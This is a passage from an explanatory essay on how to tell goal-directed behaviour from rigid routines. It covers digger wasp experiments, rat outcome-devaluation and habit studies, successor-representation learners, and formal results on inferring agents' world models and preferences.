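After the 15 trials, Brockmann put the prey back where the wasp had left it, and the wasp always pulled it in. The loop therefore lasted only as long as Brockmann kept moving the prey. A wasp that goes down forty times is slow to find a shortcut, but its routine would still get the cricket into the burrow once the observer stopped moving it.

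### Reasons to look again

A wasp that inspects its burrow again could be wasting its time or taking a cheap precaution. Suppose p is the probability that something has gone wrong in the burrow since the last visit, q the probability that the wasp can put it right, L the cost of losing the nest and c the cost of a visit. Another visit is worthwhile if

p × q × L > c.

To use invented figures, if a visit takes 10 seconds, a lost nest wastes 8 hours of work and the wasp has an even chance of fixing a problem it finds, then a visit saves time on average when p, the chance of a problem, is greater than about 1 in 1,440. Forty visits would take less than seven minutes.

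Parasites are one thing that can go wrong. Rosenheim (1987) studied a related digger wasp, Ammophila dysmica, whose nests attract parasites that live off the stored food. The wasps cleaned their nests more intensively when they detected parasites. Cleaning was somewhat effective against the larvae of one species but not against the eggs of another, so q depends on the intruder. Moved prey might also be a warning, since whatever moved it could have entered the burrow. But Fabre pointed out that flies can lay their eggs on a cricket left unattended, which makes each visit riskier, and nobody has shown that inspecting forty times is the best policy.

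Brockmann offered a different explanation. Prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards, so it makes sense to put displaced prey back in the right position first. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round, going in head first and coming out facing the prey. Such a wasp would have to learn to turn at the entrance before it could skip the visit, so it may repeat the visit because it lacks that skill. But Teschner's results suggest this is only part of the answer. Ammophila sabulosa wasps that turned above ground repeated the visit about as often as those that turned inside, and Ammophila adriaansei, which also turns above ground, could make 20 visits.

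### A fixed order with flexible steps

Some of the wasp's behaviour within the loop is quite flexible. Brockmann moved the prey in four directions and to four distances, and the wasps that completed her test found it every time and brought it back to the entrance. If the outcome is having the prey at the entrance, the wasp shows persistence in Nagel's sense, because it compensates for each disturbance. The same forty trips count as rigid only if the outcome is having the prey inside the burrow.

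The wasp in Fabre's first colony was as persistent as the people who finished the hardest version of Dubey and colleagues' platform game, but it went back to the same step while the players kept looking for another way through.

A rigid step can also be part of a more flexible plan. A pilot who keeps getting interrupted during a checklist may start again from the top each time. The pilot still wants to take off and would change the route if the weather turned bad, but someone who saw only the repeated checklist might think the pilot was acting mechanically.

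Baerends found something similar in Ammophila adriaansei. A female looks after several nests at once and brings caterpillars to each over several days. Baerends replaced a natural nest with a plaster one so he could change the number of caterpillars inside. What the wasp found on a visit without prey affected how many caterpillars it brought for the rest of that day and even the next. Yet the same species would go down into its nest up to 20 times when Baerends moved its caterpillar. He explained the contrast with a hierarchy of internal states, each of which permits only certain actions. Drawing in a caterpillar is near the bottom, where the wasp has few alternatives.

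Baerends's result shows that an observer who knew only about the repeated visits would badly underestimate how well the wasp adjusts to the state of its nest. It doesn't show that the short visit the wasp makes before dragging in prey is also an inspection, because Baerends changed what the wasp found on a separate visit.

### A purpose supplied by natural selection

A sceptic can accept all this and say that the purpose of the wasp's behaviour comes from natural selection. Wasps that checked their burrows lost fewer young, so the tendency to check spread. The wasp itself needs only a rule such as "when the prey is at the entrance, go down", and nothing in it has to represent a safe nest or a well-fed larva. On this view, the wasp is like Shah's lookup table, with natural selection in place of the table's author.

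Peter Carruthers and Ruth Millikan are among the philosophers whom Keijzer criticises for repeating the story. Carruthers wrote that the wasp seems to have "no conception of the overall goal of the sequence". Millikan wrote that it does not seem to understand its purpose well enough to know when it has achieved it. They relied on the one-sided version of the story, but their interpretation could still be right. Brockmann's adaptive explanations don't count against it, because we would expect natural selection to produce useful behaviour whether or not the wasp represents goals.

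Fabre had better evidence for this view than the forty visits. In another experiment, he took the prey and the egg out of a wasp's burrow and let the wasp go back in. It spent some time in the empty chamber, then came out and carefully sealed the entrance as if the food were still there. This wasp had just had a chance to discover that the food and egg were gone, so missing information explains its behaviour less well than it does for a wasp whose prey has been moved. It may still have failed to register that the chamber was empty. If it did register this, sealing the burrow suggests that the goal of feeding a larva was not controlling its behaviour at that moment.

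A memory of how many caterpillars are in a nest is not yet a goal, although Baerends's experiment seems to point the other way. The memory is information about the nest, much as the maze network's cheese signal is information about the cheese, and a wasp that has it could follow a rule to bring more caterpillars when there are few. The wasp might also have smaller goals, such as getting the prey to the entrance, while the larger purpose of raising young comes only from selection. Fodor's question about whether a frog aims at flies or black dots also applies here, since prey at the entrance and a fed larva normally occur together.

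One of Teschner's wasps is harder to describe with a simple rule. It was nesting on a steep sandy slope, where caterpillars often slide away even when no experimenter moves them. Six times it brought its caterpillar up to the entrance, turned round and failed to grab it before it slid away. On the seventh attempt it gripped the caterpillar by the middle, dragged it to just above the entrance and held it back with its legs while turning. This looks like a new way to reach the same outcome. However, it is a single observation of one wasp, and anyone who objects to generalising from Fabre's forty trials should be equally careful about generalising from it.

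### How much testing would show rigidity

The forty repetitions are evidence about one wasp. If a wasp has a constant probability h of breaking out of the routine on each trial, the probability that it repeats the visit n times in a row is (1 − h)ⁿ. With h = 0.05, this is 0.46 for 15 trials and 0.13 for 40. A test that stops after 15 trials would classify almost half of such wasps as rigid. If wasps become more likely to break out as the trials go on, early repetitions are even weaker evidence of rigidity.

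More trials with the same wasp also don't show how other wasps would behave. In Brockmann's experiment, 10 wasps broke out and 12 completed all 15 trials without breaking out. If the same proportion held elsewhere, a tester who tried three wasps would have a 16 per cent chance of seeing no break-outs, and one who tried five would have a 5 per cent chance. If only a tenth of wasps were capable of breaking out, the tester would need 29 wasps to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one break-out.

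These calculations assume the wasps are independent, which Fabre's results make doubtful. He could have tested a hundred wasps in his first colony without learning what the second would do. He thought the difference was hereditary, but the colonies may also have differed in soil or parasites. Testing a few wasps in each of many places would be better than testing a large number in one.

Moving the prey tests only one step of nesting, and the wasps that seem most rigid at that step may adjust well when someone changes the contents of the nest. Before calling a wasp rigid in general, an observer would have to interfere with several stages of nesting and check each time that the wasp could notice the change and perform the alternative action. Changing how much an outcome is worth to the wasp, as psychologists have done with rats and food, would also help show whether the wasp pursues that outcome.

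Even a good set of experiments can mislead if people retell only the failures. Of Brockmann's 31 wasps, 12 would each make a good anecdote about mindless repetition, and 10 would each make an equally good one about flexibility. An audience learns almost nothing about how common stuck wasps are from a storyteller who would have picked one regardless.

Keijzer suggests a psychological reason why people prefer the story of the stuck wasp. In a 2003 experiment by Barrett and Johnson, moving shapes that normally looked alive stopped looking alive to people who could control them. An observer who moves the cricket controls the wasp in much the same way, so readers may stop seeing the wasp as an agent. If so, the story persuades partly because the observer controls the wasp, and the observer has that control in any experiment of this kind, whether or not the animal has a goal.

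## Rats, devalued food and the difference between a goal and a habit

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press it in order to eat, or it may press by reflex because each pellet strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing it. The people who moved the digger wasp's cricket could not tell a goal from this kind of reflex, because they changed the wasp's situation but not the value of the outcome.

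In a revaluation test, an experimenter changes how much an outcome is worth to an agent and checks whether its actions change before it has had any new practice. Reversing the win condition in tic-tac-toe is such a test for a program that can read its rules. Nobody can tell a rat that its food has become worthless, so when the psychologists C. D. Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran a revaluation test on rats in 1981, they had to make the rats dislike the food.

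### Making the food worthless

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe the original experiment by Adams and Dickinson. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then gave them pellets and injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. One group became ill after eating the pellets, while the other received the pellets and the injections at separate times. After several pairings, the first group ate fewer pellets than the second. When both groups went back to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, the first group also pressed less.

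The procedure, called outcome devaluation, depends on each of these steps. The rats have to press for good food first, or they cannot learn what pressing brings. The illness has to follow eating rather than pressing, because otherwise it could punish the movement itself, which would weaken even a reflex. The second group had the same pellets and the same illness, so illness alone cannot explain the difference between the groups.

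The last step, testing without food, prevents the rats from learning anything new about pressing. *Stimulus control of habits* reports an experiment in which the result depended on this step. Rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as untreated rats while the levers delivered nothing. Once the levers delivered pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less. A researcher who had run only the test with pellets would have concluded that the pressing depended on the value of the food all along.

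Experimenters also have to check that the food has lost its value, because a rat that keeps pressing the lever might still like the food. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats received 40 free pellets on each of three days, followed by lithium chloride for one group and salt water for the other. The next day, they had ten minutes with a lever that delivered no pellets. The day after that, the lever delivered pellets again, to confirm that the rats given lithium chloride no longer wanted them.

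A rat that presses less in the unrewarded test must have combined two things it learned separately: that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. A reflex linking the lever to the movement can't do this. Passing a revaluation test is therefore positive evidence that an agent represents a goal. The repair tests on Breakout agents could not provide such evidence.

### Belief and desire

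In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), Heyes and Dickinson defend a standard they proposed in 1990. Their standard is that an animal's action should be explained by what the animal wants only if experiments show that the action results from a belief about what it causes, combined rationally with a desire for that outcome. *GOALIATH*, a later theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls these two requirements the belief criterion and the desire criterion.

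Devaluation tests the desire. To test the belief, experimenters change the relation between the action and the outcome, a procedure called contingency degradation. A common measure of this relation is

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press).

Suppose a pellet arrives in 5 per cent of the seconds in which the rat presses and never at other times, so that ΔP is 0.05. If the experimenter also delivers free pellets in 5 per cent of the other seconds, ΔP falls to 0. Food follows a press as often as before, but pressing no longer makes food more likely. A rat that knows what pressing achieves should press less, while a reflex that grows stronger whenever food follows a press could persist. *The three principles of action* mentions a harsher version, in which pressing stops the food from coming.

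The two criteria correspond roughly to two of the four links between a goal and success: predicting what will happen, and having a goal that controls action. The devaluation test depends on both. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that a change in value should directly affect an action only if the agent knows that the action produces the outcome and can use the outcome's present value to decide what to do. A rat that had forgotten what the lever delivers would also keep pressing, however much it disliked the food.

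In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats' lever pressing met neither of the two criteria for goal-directed action. The rats worked for pellets or sucrose solution, and they did not press any less after the experimenters degraded the contingency between pressing and reward. The experimenters then gave some of them an aversion to their reward, and these rats kept pressing too. Because the aversion had formed in the home cage, the experimenters checked that the rats also consumed less of the reward in the test box.

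Heyes and Dickinson use a pigeon's pecking as an example of an action that fails the belief criterion. The pigeon pecks at a small visual stimulus that has always come before food. The experimenter then changes the arrangement so that any peck cancels the food. The pigeon gradually stops pecking because the stimulus no longer signals food. Once it has stopped, the food comes back, so the stimulus signals food again and the pigeon resumes pecking. Their pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

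Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that an animal in such an arrangement might hold a reasonable but false belief. Chicks that lost food by approaching a bowl still got some about 30 per cent of the time, which might be enough to make approaching seem worthwhile. Heyes and Dickinson reply that this belief would not produce the cycle, because food that arrives when the pigeon has not pecked is what restores the pecking. The order of the pigeon's errors is better evidence than their number. But this evidence concerns only what controls the pecking, and the pigeon is presumably hungry and wants the food that its pecks cancel.

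### Pressing for food they refuse

In 1982 Adams reported that rats with much more training on the lever kept pressing after the food had lost its value. De Wit and colleagues call such behaviour a habit, meaning that the surroundings trigger it automatically and the goal no longer controls it. A habit in this sense is a reflex policy that an animal acquires by repetition.

A rat may keep working for a reward after it has largely stopped consuming it. In *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, rats could press one lever for saccharin solution and another for cocaine, and they preferred saccharin. Three days of pairing saccharin with illness reduced the amount they drank from 26.9 to 4.3 millilitres. In a test without rewards, they still pressed the saccharin lever more than the cocaine lever, as untreated rats did.

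These rats left most of the saccharin in the bottle, so they clearly had preferences about it, but those preferences did not control their lever pressing. The pressing was a habit. That does not show that the rats had no goals, or even that they had never pressed to get saccharin, because an action can begin as a means to an outcome and later become a habit.

Dickinson argued in 1985 that practice alone does not produce habits. A well-trained rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences how the amount of food changes with its pressing. Habits also develop with little training if the reward rate hardly depends on the rate of pressing. Suppose a pellet becomes available, on average, a minute after the rat collects the last one, and stays available until the next press. A rat that presses at random moments ten times a minute gets about 0.91 pellets a minute, and one that presses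 twice as fast gets only about 0.95. If every tenth press earned a pellet instead, pressing twice as fast would earn twice as many pellets, and the rat would easily notice the connection.

Having a choice during training seems to matter for the same reason. In an experiment that used video clips as rewards, participants who had always been free to choose between two actions later avoided the one that led to a clip they were tired of. Participants who had performed each action just as often, but with only one available at a time, later chose both equally.

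If Dickinson is right, an overtrained rat may no longer know what pressing the lever does, so its failure would partly reflect a faulty model of the world. The devaluation test alone cannot settle this, because a rat would keep pressing whether it had lost this knowledge or its desire no longer controlled its pressing.

Butterfill (2022), in *Lecture 02*, notes that the rats in Dickinson's experiments pressed less after devaluation but did not stop. If the pressing was a habit, it should not have fallen, and if it served a goal, it should have stopped. Butterfill answers that a goal-directed process and a habitual one can influence the same action at the same time. A group average could also fall partway because some rats stopped while others carried on, so experimenters need to look at individual animals before concluding that both processes influenced each rat.

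### Tasting the food again

A rat can fail a revaluation test even when its lever pressing serves a goal. In experiments that Balleine and Dickinson published from 1991 onwards, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose solution in a single session and then received lithium chloride, straight away or after a delay. Those injected straight away pressed less in the next unrewarded test only if they had tasted the sucrose again in the meantime. If the illness had taught them to expect sickness from sucrose, they should have pressed less even without that second taste.

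Balleine and Dickinson concluded that the illness leaves the rat with an aversion it does not yet know about. The rat discovers the aversion by tasting the sucrose, and only then does the new value affect its pressing. They call this incentive learning. Similarly, someone who was ill after eating a curry might look forward all day to the leftovers, then find at the first mouthful that they now taste disgusting. This person went to the fridge to get something good to eat, but their opinion of the curry was out of date.

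The rats that did not taste the sucrose again kept pressing the lever. This is better explained by the experimenter not yet having changed the value that controlled their pressing than by habit, because they had the same training as the rats that did taste it again, and those rats pressed less.

According to Dickinson and Balleine's *Motivational control of goal-directed action* (1994), the same applies to hunger and thirst, because an animal has to learn what an outcome is worth in a given state by consuming it in that state. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a researcher who trains hungry rats to work for sucrose solution, then makes them thirsty and sees no change in how they work. The researcher might conclude that the rats had never been working for the sucrose. But their behaviour does change with the shift from hunger to thirst if they have previously had both the sucrose solution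 and food pellets while thirsty. Extensively trained rats did not press less after briefly eating the food when no longer hungry, but they did after longer experience of eating it in that state. Some rats that appear to be acting from habit may therefore only need more experience of the food's new value.

The psychologist Robert Rescorla found evidence against the need for a second taste. His rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. After one of the foods had been followed by illness just once, the rats less often performed the action that had earned it, even though they had not tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues noticed that their own rats had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the food, while Rescorla's could reach it directly. In the group's earlier experiments, illness had reduced pushing at the panel whether or not the rats had tasted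 the sucrose again.

To find out whether an action's distance from the food mattered, they trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half had to press a lever and then pull a chain, and the other half had to do the reverse. In a single session with sucrose as the reward, the rats performed each action about six times a minute. Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately afterwards, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to connect it with the sucrose. In the next day's unrewarded test, the rats that had received it immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. When sucrose became available again, these rats soon cut back on both actions.

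In a second experiment, all the rats became ill immediately after the session, and then half tasted the sucrose again while the others got water. The extra taste reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second. The same rat could therefore pass a revaluation test at one step of a sequence and fail it at another. Balleine and colleagues think that actions close to the food respond to a different process, in which signals of food directly encourage or discourage approach. If so, passing the test is also weaker evidence of a goal, because an action close to the food may decline without the rat using any knowledge of what the action brings.

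The claim that a rat must taste the devalued food before it presses less can be tested, because experimenters can give the rat a taste and see whether its pressing falls. Without such a test, incentive learning could excuse any failure, since someone could always suggest that the animal needed one more taste. Heyes and Dickinson accept that no single experiment is decisive, because behaviour that fails to change may only show that the experimenter changed the wrong thing. But they also warn that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires are very hard to get rid of, and that people will apply them to sunflowers turning towards the sun unless someone specifies when they are unacceptable, as the tasting test does.

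### The trouble with producing habits in people

Experimenters have found it difficult to get people to form habits, though people ought to form them at least as readily as rats. By 2018 only one experiment had shown that more practice made people less sensitive to devaluation. Participants learned to press keys for two snacks and then ate one of them until they were tired of it. The 15 people who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than the 16 who had trained for one day.

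De Wit and colleagues report five attempts to get a similar result. In the first, 74 students learned to avoid mildly unpleasant electric shocks. A white rectangle on the left of the screen signalled a coming shock to the left wrist, and pressing the left pedal prevented it. The right side worked the same way. One group had 6 practice trials and the other had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the participants that this wrist would get no more shocks, and ran nine more trials without shocks. Anyone who had formed a habit should still have pressed the pedal for the disconnected wrist.

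Longer training did not produce stronger habits in this experiment, in a version with loud noises, in a task with rewards, or in two attempts to repeat the snack experiment. The tests may be at fault, since 99 trials are very few compared with years of daily practice, and announcing that a wrist is safe may prompt people to think about what they are doing. Outside the laboratory, Butterfill cites a study in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it than people with a weak habit, even when it was stale and they disliked it.

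People with obsessive-compulsive disorder tend to do badly on devaluation tests. De Wit and colleagues argue that if the amount of practice hardly affects the results of these tests, the cause is more likely to be trouble using goals to control actions than overly strong habits. Either problem can produce the same score.

A later experiment did produce habits, using a phone game that people played in daily life. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation. However, the more engaged players, who got more practice and more rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. So even in this experiment, counting how often a person had performed the action was not enough to tell whether they were acting from habit.

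### Three kinds of learner

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the distinction between habits and goals. A model-free learner stores a value for each action, an estimate of the discounted reward that will follow. It learns these values from experience without recording what each action leads to. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth, and uses this to work out the best action when it has to choose.

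Peter Dayan described a third kind of learner, which stores a successor representation, a prediction of how much time it will spend in each future situation. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines it as

M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ I(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ],

where the sum runs over all time steps t from 0 onwards and I is 1 if the agent is in situation s′ at time t and 0 otherwise. M therefore counts expected visits to s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less. In the notation of *Reward Bases*, the value of a starting point x is

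V(x) = Σ M(x, y) r(y),

where r(y) is the reward in situation y and the sum runs over all situations. The learner keeps its predictions M apart from its rewards r, so when a reward changes, it can recalculate every value without further practice.

Suppose an agent chooses between rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which holds 10 points. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which holds 1 point. With γ = 0.9, the successor representation for room 1 contains 1 for room 1, 0.9 for room 3 and 0.81 for room 5. The value of room 1 is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and the value of room 2 is 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. All three learners choose room 1.

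Now an experimenter starts the agent in rooms 3 and 4, so that it finds out about a change without going through rooms 1 and 2 again. In one version, the rewards in rooms 5 and 6 have changed places. In the other, the rewards are the same, but room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. In both versions, room 2 is now the better choice. The table gives the values each learner assigns to rooms 1 and 2 when it next chooses between them, assuming it has fully learned whatever it just saw.

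| What the learner stores | Before | Rewards swapped | Transitions swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action values | 8.1 and 0.81 | 8.1 and 0.81 (wrong choice) | 8.1 and 0.81 (wrong choice) |
| Successor representation and rewards | 8.1 and 0.81 | 0.81 and 8.1 (right choice) | 8.1 and 0.81 (wrong choice) |
| Model of transitions and rewards | 8.1 and 0.81 | 0.81 and 8.1 (right choice) | 0.81 and 8.1 (right choice) |

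The first learner has not entered room 1 since the change, so its stored value is out of date in both versions. The second multiplies the new rewards by its old predictions, which works only if those predictions are still correct. The third follows the new route step by step. With enough practice from the beginning, all three would learn to choose room 2.

A devaluation experiment resembles the version with swapped rewards, so a rat that passes it could be using a successor representation or planning with a model. A rat that keeps pressing for food it refuses to eat behaves like the learner with stored action values.

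The same comparison applies to the altered video games. Raising the paddle in Breakout or stopping the traffic in Freeway changes what the player's actions lead to, but not what the outcomes are worth. The learner with a successor representation explicitly records what each room is worth, and changing that record redirects it at once, so it has a represented goal by the definition used for the thermostat. Yet when the transitions change, it makes the same wrong choice as the learner that stores only action values. Failure after such a change therefore cannot show which of the two kinds of learner an agent is.

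Researchers cannot easily run a devaluation test on most game-playing agents, because a frozen policy does not receive the reward. Editing the cheese signal in a maze network came closer, but it seems to have changed the location the network registered for the cheese rather than the cheese's value.

The match between habits and model-free learning is also looser than the table suggests. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* proposes that Shah's two tic-tac-toe players differ in roughly this way, with the lookup table as the model-free one. A commenter replied that powerful model-free agents usually seem goal-directed too. The same discussion describes an agent that gets through a maze by keeping its right hand on the wall. It has no model of any maze, but it can get through new ones if they have no detached walls. However, it would walk to the exit just as reliably if the exit had become worthless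 to it.

*Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* argues that there is no coherent theory of how the two systems work and interact, and that there is much confusion about what their names mean. The phone experiment gives this some support, since an exploratory analysis found that model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour and not with habits. The way an agent was trained also does not settle whether it is goal-directed, since the Sokoban network that builds and revises routes came from model-free training.

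### People and changed transitions

In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues studied how people choose after either rewards or transitions change. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task of this type. Participants first see two sequences of three pictures that end in different rewards. They then see only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the third pictures swapped. Finally, they say which of the two starting pictures they prefer.

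Momennejad and colleagues found that people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions, as a successor representation would predict. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* adds that people also had difficulty when the change required a different choice later in the sequence. Momennejad and colleagues called this a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit", because a prediction about where events lead resists change, rather than a movement.

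A planner could show the same difference if it learned about transitions more slowly than about rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* compares people's choices with simulations that include such a planner. With each observation, it closes 90 per cent of the gap between its estimate and what it observes for rewards, but only 30 per cent for transitions. In the example with the rooms, seeing the swapped rewards once would lower its estimate for room 5 from 10 to 1.9 and raise the one for room 6 from 1 to 9.1, so it would switch to room 2. After seeing the swapped transitions once, it would still give the old route a 70 per cent chance. It would value room 1 at 5.9 and room 2 at 3.0, so it would wrongly choose room 1. After seeing them a second time, it would value the rooms at 4.4 and 4.5 and switch to room 2.

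A person who keeps choosing the old first picture may therefore be relying on stored predictions or planning with a map that is only partly updated. Neither explanation gives any reason to doubt that the person wants the larger reward.

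## Formal results on separating goals from beliefs and abilities

A person with an out-of-date map can want the larger reward and still choose the smaller one. Computer scientists have made this idea precise by treating what an agent wants, what it believes and how well it acts as separate quantities. They have proved what an agent must know to cope with a changed environment, and that nobody can work out what it wants from its behaviour alone.

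### What an agent must know to cope with a change

An agent can do well across a wide enough range of changes only if it has learned how the parts of its environment affect one another. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved this in *Robust agents learn causal world models* using regret, δ. Regret is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result.

A causal model records which variables directly affect which others, and how probable each value of a variable is given its causes. Suppose an agent has no regret after any change to the value of any variable, or any random mixture of such changes. Richens and Everitt prove that, except in a few finely tuned environments, its choices then determine the causal model of everything that affects the reward. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, its choices determine an approximate model, and the error grows in proportion to the regret.

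One example in the paper is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 per cent of patients in the old ward have an illness that the doctor cannot detect. The doctor scores a point for treating an ill patient or leaving a healthy one alone, so treating everyone is best. In the new ward, a random share q of patients have already received a cure, so the share who are ill is 0.8 × (1 − q). Treating everyone is best until q reaches 0.375, when half the patients are ill. An observer who asks the doctor about wards with different values of q, and finds that the answer changes at 0.375, can work out that the doctor's figure for the share of ill patients in the old ward was 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8. The proof uses the same method, calculating the model from the mixtures of changes at which the best choice switches.

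Another doctor wants the same thing but believes that only 60 per cent of patients in the old ward are ill, and yet another treats everyone by reflex. The table gives the share of patients each doctor handles correctly.

| Doctor | Old ward | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has the goal and an accurate belief | 80% | 56% | 60% |
| Has the goal and a mistaken belief | 80% | 44% | 60% |
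| Treats everyone by reflex | 80% | 56% | 40% |

The mistaken belief does no harm in the old ward, where the doctor only needs to know that more than half the patients are ill. In a ward where q is 0.3, it leads the doctor to estimate that 42 per cent are ill and treat nobody, when the true figure is 56 per cent. A tester who tried only that ward would see the doctor with the goal fail and the reflex doctor succeed.

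Richens and Everitt hold the objective fixed, so the theorem applies whatever the agent wants. An agent without a good causal model will do badly after at least one of the changes even if its goal is exactly right. They also prove that an accurate causal model contains enough information to work out the best policy after any of these changes. So if an agent known to have the right goal fails after a change, this suggests a flaw in its causal model or in its ability to use that model.

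The theorem assumes that someone tells the agent what has changed, whereas a Breakout agent is not told that the paddle is higher. Coping with an unannounced change is at least as hard, so it requires at least as much knowledge. The proof also covers only decisions that do not affect the reward by changing the environment, such as predictions, so it does not apply to video games. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this restriction, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions.

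A sceptic can accept the theorem and still doubt that a robust agent wants anything, because a table listing the best treatment for every value of q would also count as having learned the model. Anyone could calculate the model from the table.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

A second theorem covers environments that the agent's actions change, and varies the goal instead of the environment. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) consider agents that receive a goal along with each task, such as reaching one place and then another. For every goal made up of at most n steps, the agent must satisfy

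P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds),

where δ is now a failure rate. They prove that the agent's choices then determine, approximately, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another. The approximation improves as the agent fails less often or can handle longer goals. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have learned an accurate model if it keeps to that rate on long enough goals.

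In the proof, the agent must choose between two goals that it cannot achieve together, and its choice indicates which one is more likely to succeed. For example, the agent might have to bet on whether an action will work more than k times in n attempts. The value of k at which it changes its bet is close to the number of times the action usually works.

Richens and colleagues' theorem assumes a finite, fully visible environment with fixed rules, in which the agent can get from any situation to any other. It does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, since such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities of moving between situations. In an experiment with 20 situations and 5 actions, all the agents failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model from the agents' choices, so total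 failure at one task does not show that an agent lacks a model of its world.

An agent trained only on ordinary Breakout is never given different goals to pursue, so this theorem does not imply that it has a model, however well it plays. It should therefore not be very surprising if its performance collapses after a small change to the game.

Richens and colleagues also show that coping with a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp and a buzzer at the same moment. An agent can achieve any goal involving the lamp or the buzzer without knowing which one triggers the other. But if someone disconnects the buzzer, the agent needs to know which triggers which to predict whether the lamp will still work. An agent could therefore pursue any goal it is given in the original environment and still fail when the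 environment changes.

In both theorems, the agent receives a label for the change or the goal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* removes the label, so the agent has only its own experience to rely on, and any information about its present environment has to be in its memory. The agents in the Atari comparison saw only the last four frames, which could hold little of this information.

### Three explanations of the same behaviour

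These theorems start from a known goal, but in the argument about brittleness the goal is what is in dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into a policy π, possibly with mistakes:

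p(R) = π.

An observer sees only π and has to work out p and R. Suppose an agent always goes right when it could go left or right. At least three pairs explain this:

- Right is worth 1 and left 0, and the agent picks the most valuable action.
- Right is worth −1 and left 0, and the agent picks the least valuable action.
- Both are worth 0, and the agent goes right whatever they are worth.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that, for any policy, however complicated, one can construct three pairs of a planner and a reward function that produce it: a fully rational planner that maximises a reward, an anti-rational planner that minimises the negative of that reward, and a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward is. The third is what the sceptic calls a reflex policy. Watching the agent in more situations cannot show which pair is correct, because all three pairs produce the same behaviour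 in every situation.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify an agent's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. A program that produces any pair can also produce the policy by applying p to R, and a few more lines turn the policy into one of the three pairs above. These pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. An explanation that people would find reasonable has to describe the agent's particular biases as well as its wishes, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without proving it, that this makes it longer. Reversing both the values and the planner gives a pair of about the same length, so a chess champion's play can be explained about as simply by a wish to lose and the worst possible planning as by a wish to win and good planning.

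So behaviour alone cannot show that a brittle agent has only reflexes or that a successful agent has a goal. To reach either conclusion, an observer needs assumptions about what agents are likely to want and how sensibly they pursue it, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues were able to calculate whether behaviour comes from an agent or a device because they gave each possible goal and device a weight in advance. Experiments on rats need such an assumption too. A rat that presses a lever less after the food has made it ill could, in principle, have that response built into its policy. Psychologists infer a goal because they assume that illness lowers the value of the food and that the same value affects both eating and pressing.

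Looking inside an agent can help identify its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a strong hand that only one unlikely hand can beat, but Bob has been betting as if he has it. Alice matches Bob's bet, either to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win. Her bet is the same either way, but her decision procedure differs. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and tells her to bet when that chance is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's confidence and tells her to bet when that chance is below one half, she wants to lose. This method works only if the observer correctly identifies what each part of the procedure stands for. Making that identification is also the main difficulty in interpreting the cheese signal in the maze network.

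### Inferring a goal from a mistake

The most common assumption in this field is that agents make random mistakes but make costly ones less often. If V(a) is the value of action a, the agent chooses it with probability

P(a) = e^(βV(a)) / Σ e^(βV(b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. When β is 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. An observer can then work backwards from actions to values. The psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum used this approach, called inverse planning, to explain how people infer one another's goals.

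The assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. Someone who intends to quit smoking but gives in every evening would appear to want cigarettes more than health. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman therefore allowed for biases such as planning only a short way ahead or giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and inferred the biases and preferences together. This gives an answer because they considered only a few plausible kinds of planner.

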